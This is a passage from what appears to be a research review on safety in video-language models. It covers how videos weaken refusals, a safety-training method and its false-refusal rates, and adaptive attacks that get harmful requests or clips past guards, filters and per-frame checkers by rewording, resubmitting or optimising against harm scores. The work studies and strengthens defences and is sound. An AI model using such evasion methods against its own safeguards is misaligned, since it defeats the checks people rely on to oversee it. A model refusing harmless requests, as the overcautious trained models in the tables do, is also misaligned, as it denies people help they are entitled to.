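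Some of the loss may occur because the video gives the model the information it needs to help. In *V-DEAL*'s tests, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91% of harmless-sounding questions without the accompanying video, but only 14% with it. If some of VideoSafetyEval's requests also depend on the video, the rates measured without it overstate safety.

Learning to process video doesn't necessarily erase a model's refusal training, but including a video can stop the model from using it. Sun and colleagues compared 13 video models with the language models they were built on, using text alone, and 8 of the video models did better. VideoLLaMA3-2B had a defence success rate of 89.3% on text, up from 77.7% for its language model, but only 18.4% when the video was included.

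Sun and colleagues conclude that the video's harmful content is the main cause. Extra tokens alone don't seem to explain it, since repeating one harmful image for up to 60 frames barely changed the results. But their figures for harmless videos complicate this conclusion.

| Model | Request alone | With a harmless video | With a harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 89.3% | 21.5% | 18.4% |
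| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.2% | 34.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.1% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 66.7% | 57.3% |

In three of the four models, most of the loss occurs even with a harmless video. The comparison is rough because the harmless videos were paired with different requests, but it suggests that almost any video can weaken a refusal.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's defence success rate fell from 73.2% at the lowest frame rate tested to 47.4% at the highest. More frames help a checker find harm but may make the answering model less safe, which is a reason to give the extra frames to a separate guard.

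### How VideoSafety-R1 is trained

Sun and colleagues' remedy, VideoSafety-R1, uses 46,000 training examples. Each contains a video, a request, and an answer with written reasoning, which a Qwen model produced from templates. In the first stage, the model learns to notice harm:

1. The developers add one trainable alarm token to the end of the visual sequence and another to the end of the text sequence.
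2. They train the model to answer 6,000 of the safety examples and 4,000 general ones, so that it gets used to the new tokens.
3. They then add a small classifier, which has to tell from the internal values at each alarm token whether the video or the text is harmful.

In step 3, training minimises

L = L_answer + 0.1 × L_video + 0.1 × L_text

where L_answer is the error in the written answer and the other two terms are the classifier's errors. The classifier can succeed only if information about harm reaches the alarm tokens, so training pushes the model to carry that information forward.

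The second stage teaches the model to reason about the harm. With another 15,000 examples, it learns a fixed format: a safe-or-unsafe label for the video, another for the request, its reasoning and an answer. For the last 25,000 examples, it writes several answers to each, and reinforcement learning favours those with an above-average reward. The reward is

r = r_format + α × r_ROUGE + r_v + r_t

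Here r_format rewards the correct format, r_v and r_t reward correct labels for the video and the request, and r_ROUGE measures how many words the answer shares with a safe reference answer. The weight α is 0.1 if both labels are correct and 0.6 otherwise, so overlap with the reference counts for more when the model gets either label wrong.

Suppose a correct format and each correct label earn 1 point, and four answers all have a ROUGE score of 0.4. Two have both labels right and earn 3.04 each. The other two have one label wrong and earn 2.24 each. The mean is 2.64 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the first two more likely and the others less likely.

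This reward does not directly measure whether the final answer is safe. A model that labels everything correctly and then gives dangerous help loses little reward, because the reference answer then has a weight of only 0.1. Even so, varying the weight raised the defence success rate on harmful videos from 81.5% to 89.5%.

### Gains, and refusals of harmless requests

The table shows results before and after training. The first four rows give defence success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused. FigStep hides harmful requests in pictures of text.

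| Test | VideoLLaMA3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSafetyEval, harmful video and request | 18.4% → 89.5% | 54.0% → 91.7% | 57.3% → 95.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | 30.1% → 89.2% | 31.2% → 80.6% | 34.2% → 98.0% |
| VLGuard (images) | 42.4% → 86.7% | 57.4% → 94.2% | 47.0% → 99.6% |
| FigStep (images) | 65.2% → 80.2% | 22.2% → 69.1% | 23.8% → 87.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% → 13.4% | 1.0% → 0.8% | 2.8% → 1.0% |

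The advertised 71.1% improvement is the gain of 71.1 percentage points in the first cell. The training examples come from the same pool of videos and machine-written requests as this test, so the image benchmarks are better evidence that what the model learned generalises.

Ordinary fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain on video, raising VideoLLaMA3-2B from 18.4% to 74.0%. The alarm tokens added 4 points and their classifier another 5. Reinforcement learning mattered much more on MM-SafetyBench, where the first stage reached only 40.3% and the complete method reached 89.2%.

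VideoLLaMA3-2B's average score on five general video benchmarks fell by only 0.66 points. Writing out the reasoning raised the time per answer from 5.1 to 11.8 seconds in a test on 50 examples.

The most noticeable drawback of the training is that VideoLLaMA3-2B, in the table's last row, refuses more harmless requests. Out of 10,000, it would refuse 1,340 after training, compared with 70 before. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reinforcement learning in its original training. That explanation fits the Qwen results but rests on very few models.

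Other training methods differed widely in how often they made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse harmless requests. The model scored 100% on VideoSafetyEval's harmful pairs after fine-tuning on VLGuard's image data, but it also refused 99.8% of harmless requests. SPA-VL, which trains on preferred and rejected answers about images, reached 86.9% with no false refusals. Training on images alone therefore closed most of the gap to VideoSafety-R1's 95.4%, although the model's answers were less helpful.

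### Why training causes false refusals

Research on text models offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model learns to associate refusal with all the cues that tend to appear in dangerous requests, including cues that are harmless in themselves. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training made text models refuse over 20% of requests that merely sounded toxic. According to the paper, this happens because learning to refuse one request raises the chance that the model will refuse others it treats as similar.

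Something similar could well happen with pictures. If most training videos with knives come with refusals, a model may start refusing questions about cooking. Both the training data and the test should therefore include harmless videos with the same objects and settings.

### When the harm is only in the video

VideoSafetyEval's harmful pairs match a harmful video with a harmful request, so a model can refuse because of the words alone. To separate the two sources of harm, *V-DEAL* combines 5,020 videos from three benchmarks with openly harmful questions and with harmless-sounding ones on the same topic, then repeats the questions without the videos. *Video-SafetyBench*, which supplied some of the videos, had already found that harmless-sounding questions got more unsafe answers. The table averages *V-DEAL*'s results over its six models.

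| Input | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Other safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful question, no video | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Harmless-sounding question, no video | 12% | 41% | 46% |
| Harmful video, openly harmful question | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Harmful video, harmless-sounding question | 48% | 14% | 37% |

Five of the six models gave unsafe answers more often when the question sounded harmless than when it was openly harmful. The exception, MiniCPM-V-4.5, gave unsafe answers to 55% of harmless-sounding questions and 64% of openly harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers, and its published instructions mention only the text of the answer, so it may have misjudged some answers whose danger depends on the video.

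This behavioural test is the first of *V-DEAL*'s three levels of diagnosis. The second tests whether the models understood the videos by having them describe the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and number of people, and write a summary. Their average accuracy on the four attributes was 91%, but this is weak evidence that they recognised harm. A model can count people correctly without recognising danger, and it can score well on weapons by usually answering "none".

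The test of harmful intent is more convincing. About 90% of the models' answers at least partly matched the reference, yet 48% of answers to harmless-sounding questions were unsafe. If the intent test's 300 videos are typical, the models misunderstood about 10% of videos. Even if every one of those led to an unsafe answer, at least 38% of all answers were unsafe although the model could recognise the harm when asked. The model may not have considered that harm while answering another question. Similarly, Gemini detected more implicit harm when the prompt listed what to look for.

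At the third level, *V-DEAL* looks for a tendency to refuse in the model's internal values. It takes the average values for requests the model refused, μ_refusal, and for other requests, μ_other, and calculates a direction:

w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

The refusal score of a new input is the dot product of its internal values with w, averaged over four layers. If the two averages were (4, 3) and (0, 0), w would be (0.8, 0.6), and an input with values (1, 2) would score 2.0.

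In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question scored lower than the openly harmful question, whether or not the video accompanied it. The direction came from text and image data, but it also separated refusals from other answers about videos, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.96. This supports the idea that harmful words trigger refusal more strongly than harmful footage does. However, *V-DEAL* had no harmless videos for comparison, so its results don't separate the effect of harmful footage from the effect of having a video at all.

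This is a problem for VideoSafety-R1, which labels the video and the request separately. The man forcing the car door would count as an unsafe video with a safe request. In a training example published by Sun and colleagues, the model gets this combination of labels and reasons that it should answer truthfully. That is right for a question about how to protect personal data, but wrong for the question about the car. The model's written reasoning could in principle distinguish the two cases, but the reward has no label for whether the video and request are dangerous together. A third label for this would be an obvious addition.

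### Other ways to make models refuse

*V-DEAL* also tested a remedy that needs no training, a prompt telling the model to examine both the video and the question, treat any realistic chance of harm as harmful, and refuse when unsure. On half of the harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions, unsafe answers fell to an average of 0.8%. Adding eight examples of safe answers lowered the average to 0.09%.

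On one benchmark, the prompt alone produced 0.14% unsafe answers, slightly better than the 0.34% published for SEA, a fine-tuning method. But *V-DEAL* reports no test on harmless requests, and InternVideo2.5 refused all 2,510 questions when given the eight examples. Qwen2.5-VL's results were more encouraging, since 63% of its responses under the prompt alone were safe answers rather than refusals.

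*SafeVid* (2025) gives a language model detailed descriptions of videos and has it reason about them under written safety rules, producing 350,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The video model then learns to prefer the better ones. This improved safety by up to 42.39% on *SafeVid*'s own benchmark. The method's main weakness is that the language model can't flag harm that the descriptions leave out.

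*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) adds "risk prototypes" to make a model more sensitive to visual danger. It reports no unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on *Video-SafetyBench*'s openly harmful questions. With the strongest rival method, only 1.53% of answers were unsafe, so there was little room for improvement, and harmless-sounding questions would be a harder test.

### What this means for external guards

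Because recognising harm and refusing are separate abilities, a service can assign them to separate parts. An external guard scores the input for harm, and ordinary software blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. The software applies that threshold however politely the question is worded. The separation also means that a model's good descriptions of harmful videos don't show it is safe to use as an assistant, and that a model that often gives dangerous help may still make a decent guard.

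The guard has to judge the video and the request together, because one that reads only the request would let through the question about the car door. *V-DEAL*'s intent test used only harmful videos, so it gives no false alarm rate and doesn't show how well its models would work as guards.

A developer can test the guard and the answering model on the same clip with different requests. For the clip of the car door, the developer could ask openly for harmful instructions, ask the harmless-sounding "How does he do that?", and ask for a description of the incident for a police report. A good system would refuse the first two requests and answer the third.

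## Attackers who adapt to the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against the whole system, including the sampler, the checks and the model behind them. Most evidence on defences against harmful video comes from replays, in which researchers collect harmful videos or attacks first and then count how many the defence stops. A replay measures protection against people who don't respond to the defence, but a real uploader can change a blocked video and try again.

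Jiang and colleagues, who built the cleaning method VideoPure, show the difference with a formula. If d is a cleaner and f the model it protects, an attacker who knows only f looks for a video x that f gets wrong, and the cleaner may undo the attack. An adaptive attacker treats the two as a single model,

F(x) = f(d(x))

and looks for an x that F gets wrong. Against a moderation system, this means looking for a harmful video that passes every check at once.

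The difficulty depends on the attacker's access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- With full access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the result.
- With access to scores, the attacker can submit inputs and see how confident the system is.
- With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the final answer or verdict.

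An uploader usually sees only whether a video stays up. But if the platform uses a guard with public weights, the uploader can test attacks on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests should allow the attacker many attempts or a lot of computing time, because a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure.

Keeping the defence secret may help less than expected. Nasr and colleagues tested a text defence that relies on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

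### What happened to defences for images and text

Researchers first ran into this problem with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Adding a detector didn't help much, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector together. Training on altered inputs gave meaningful protection only when developers kept optimising the alterations against the model during training.

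Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on how the prompt is written, a benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95%.

Four of the 12 defences were separate filters, placed much as a guard model would be. An attacker who could see the filter's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful attacks looked so ordinary that a stricter threshold would also have flagged much harmless text. These filters look for hidden instructions in text, and most are small classifiers, so the result applies to video guards only by analogy.

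Larger guard models have done no better. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 detected every harmful prompt under a generic attack, but only one in 50 when the attacker optimised against its harm score. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 92% to zero. The paper's own defence, LADE, still flagged 24 of the 50 prompts when the attacker knew all its components. With so few prompts, its true detection rate could be from about 35% to 61%.

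The closest evidence on video concerns anomaly detectors, which look for unusual events in surveillance footage. According to *FrameShield* (2025), two detectors built on multimodal language models performed much worse when a strong attack altered the video's pixels. The paper's own detector, whose training included such attacks, performed better under attack. Training it on weak attacks did not make it more robust, which matches the earlier experience with images.

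### An attack on the order-aware detector

Cao, Guo and colleagues tested their order-aware detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector had previously separated harmful clips from their shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74. The attacker searched for clips that the judge would rate as harmful both in order and shuffled, which lowered the AUC to 0.52, close to chance. When the researchers combined the detector with per-frame checks, attacker success stayed near 30%.

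The two checks complement each other because harm is hard to hide from both. Suppose the clip of the push on the jetty has a harm score of 0.80 in order and 0.30 when shuffled, a difference of 0.50, which shows that much of the harm lies in the order. To remove that difference and keep the clip harmful, the attacker needs the shuffled version to score close to 0.80. Shuffling destroys the sequence, so the harm must then come from what the frames show, such as a visible injury, and a per-frame checker has a chance of catching it. If the attacker removes the injury, the harm depends on the order again.

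This reasoning also applies to uploaded video, because harm that survives shuffling doesn't depend on order. But the harm may still not be visible in any single frame. For example, a racist comparison between two scenes can survive shuffling even though each scene looks harmless alone. The per-frame checker can also fail to recognise harm that is plainly visible.

The AUC of 0.52 comes from comparing each clip with its own shuffled copy, so if both versions are harmful, a detector that scores them equally isn't making a mistake. The result shows that the order signal disappeared, but not that a service using the judge's harm score would have let the clip through. The 30% figure comes without a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless clips the combined defence would block. Both figures come from generated clips, where the attacker controls only the prompt. An uploader, who controls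 every frame, may be able to do more to evade the defence.

### Rewording requests and trying again

A second test, from the study of streaming generators by Cao, Ding and colleagues, examined layered defences. A text filter blocked 366 of 374 harmful requests. The researchers then had the filter's own model reword each blocked request up to eight times, and 154 of the 366 (42.1%) eventually got past the filter. The resulting streams averaged 14.93 harmful frames without another defence, and 2.59 with the stream guard, in which a small scorer decides when to call a video-language model.

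Rewording also removed much of the harm. Only about 52 of the 154 streams showed harmful frames without the guard, and about 19 did with it. Averaged over all 366 requests, including those that never passed the filter, viewers would see 6.3 harmful frames per request with the filter alone and 1.1 with both layers.

The guard removed 83% of the harmful frames from the reworded requests, down from 95% for the original ones. The researchers conclude that it holds up because it left a similar number of harmful frames in both cases, 2.59 and 2.35 respectively, but the original streams contained far more harm to begin with. When the harm began immediately, the guard removed none of the disturbing imagery and hardly any of the sequential action.

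This is good evidence for having a second layer, but it isn't an adaptive test of the guard. The rewording was aimed at the text filter, and nobody optimised the requests against the scorer or the video model. The streams are also generated, whereas an uploaded video has no request to reword.

The same researchers tested an attacker who can't see the guard but may submit each request up to four times. For 34% of the harmful requests, at least one stream ran to the end. Some of these streams probably showed no harm, since the same figure is 100% without a defence. Total exposure per request is more informative. It rose from 2.53 frames with a single attempt to 8.28 with up to four. When the video model checked every chunk, exposure rose from 0.91 to 2.34 frames. A service could limit this exposure by counting a user's blocked streams and refusing further attempts.

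### When a test overstates the attack

Cao, Guo and colleagues found a serious measurement error in their own work. They had built a search for prompts whose clips would look harmful as a whole but pass the per-frame checker. Success depended heavily on the random seed. For 32% of the targets, one of two seeds gave such a clip and the other didn't. In an early run, the search tried 13 prompts per target, kept the best one and measured its success on the same seed used to choose it. This gave an apparent success rate of 46.7%, but on new seeds the chosen prompts succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

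Luck alone can produce much of this difference. Suppose each prompt has a chance p of success on a given seed, so that it fails with a chance of 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K prompts fail with a chance of (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 7.5% and K = 6, a search that had learned nothing would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.925⁶, or 37%, of targets. With 13 prompts, the figure is 64%. The early run's 46.7% is lower, perhaps because variations on one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

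Reusing the seed doesn't explain the whole drop. The rate for the original, unsearched wording also fell, from 11.7% to 5.3%, and the early run covered only 60 targets instead of 123. It is therefore fairer to compare the search with the original wording within each run. The search succeeded four times as often in the early run but only 1.4 times as often in the later one, and that smaller advantage could easily be chance.

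Both rates can be useful if researchers say what each one measures. Someone who gets a harmful clip on the thirteenth attempt still has the clip, so the higher rate measures what an attacker can achieve in 13 attempts. The lower rate measures how often the chosen prompt works when reused. The same problem arises with uploaded video when a checker starts from a random frame, so researchers who pick a video because it passed on one random draw need to score it on new draws.

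*False Floors* (2026), a study of safety evaluations for language models, uses half of its repeated runs to choose attacks and the other half to score them. According to the paper, this split does not test how well the attacks work on unseen tasks, which would also require a separate set of tasks.

An attack can also look stronger than it is if the automatic judge wrongly counts its outputs as harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that an optimiser may find such outputs, because automatic judges are models too. In Cao, Guo and colleagues' search, the same model rewarded the prompts and judged the results. People confirmed most of its verdicts of harm on ordered clips, so the error was probably modest in that case.

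### When a test overstates the defence

Testing a defence against only a few attempts makes it look better than it is. In the rewording test, the text filter let through 2.2% of the blocked requests after one attempt and 42.1% after eight. Cao, Guo and colleagues' prompt search tried 13 candidates per target and didn't beat the original wording, but a more persistent attacker might.

Results also depend on which model plays the attacker. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a text guard blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model, even when that model had the guard's list of permitted requests. But the attackers were commercial models with safety training, and they refused to make between 17% and 71% of the first attacks. Counting refusals as blocked attacks would overstate the guard's success. For example, if the attacker refused 50 of 100 attempts and the guard stopped 35 of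 the other 50, the measured block rate would be 85%, although the guard stopped only 70% of the attacks actually made.

People can also find attacks that automated methods miss. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so the result doesn't show how well one attacker would do.

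A defence may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. Cleaning methods often add random noise or contain steps that make it hard to calculate which change to the pixels would help the attacker. Researchers have developed ways around both problems, and Jiang and colleagues used several of them against VideoPure. Even so, one of their adaptive attacks did less damage than a simpler one. Researchers can allow for this by running both attacks and reporting whichever result is worse for the defence.

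For the same reason, a fixed attack can be enough to show that a defence is weak. Zhu and colleagues checked the attacks in DEFTEVAL, their test of 11 cleaning methods, only against undefended models, yet cleaning recovered very few of the missed videos. An attacker who adapted to the cleaning could still use these attacks, so adaptation wouldn't make the cleaning look better.

Most tests also assume that the attacker wants harmful content to pass. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a guard flag harmless images, which can deny service to ordinary users. In a cascade, such attacks could also use up the slow check's computing time. In the earlier example, the slow check received 590 of 10,000 uploads. If attackers added 500 harmless videos that triggered the fast screen, the slow check's workload would rise by 85%, even if it cleared them all.

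### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

| Defence | Adaptive test | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame checker | Yes, on generated clips | Scores from the checker and judge, 13 candidate prompts | Harmful clips passed for 44% of sequential-action targets, compared with 33% without the search |
| Random frame offset | A calculation, not an experiment | Knows the sampling rule but not the random draw | Coverage of a four-second run stays at 53% in the two-minute example |
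| Request-guided sampling | Yes | Knows the number of frames, but needs no access to the main model's internals | The sampler can skip most or all harmful frames |
| Order-aware detector | Yes, on generated clips | Optimises against the harm scores | AUC fell to 0.52; success stayed near 30% with per-frame checks added |
| Stream guard | Only in part | Rewords requests to pass the text filter, or resubmits them | 2.59 harmful frames after rewording; 8.28 with up to four attempts |
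| VideoPure | Yes, on everyday actions | Full access to the classifier and the cleaner | 63% to 89% accuracy under an attack written for this type of cleaning |
| Cleaning against hidden harm (DEFTEVAL) | No | Attacks fixed in advance | Average recovery of 3% to 5% |
| Whole-clip guards, upload cascades, fingerprint matching and safety training | Unclear | – | The main results come from fixed test sets or live traffic |

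The per-frame checker is weaker than its result suggests, because a third of the targets got past it without any adaptation. Per-frame checks can also fail when someone uses a video to get harmful help from a model. In *SceneJail* (2026), one form of attack still succeeded 72.25% of the time on average when the target model checked every frame first.

Good benchmark scores for the whole-clip guards SafeWatch, OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and SafeLens are little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who optimises against them. The failures of text guards and anomaly detectors give reason to expect large drops in performance when the attacker has full access to the guard. It is not known how large the drops would be when an uploader sees only the final verdict.

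The live experiments by ByteDance and TikTok involved real uploaders, some of whom were presumably trying to avoid moderation. But the COEF-VQ test lasted only ten days. Uploaders may need longer to notice a new system and learn what gets past it, so a platform should keep measuring how much harmful video the system misses after launch.

Attackers can study the exact rule used in fingerprint matching, because PDQ and TMK+PDQF are open source. Some ordinary edits prevented a match in the Australian tests, and an attacker who searched for the least noticeable edit that does so would probably do better.

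Nasr and colleagues tested text defences that closely resemble the safety training and safety prompts used for video models. In their adaptive test, Circuit Breakers, which trains the model itself, failed against every harmful request, and an optimised safety prompt failed against 98%. *V-DEAL*'s prompt nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but that test used a fixed set of questions. Many of the text defences had similarly good reported results before anyone attacked them adaptively.
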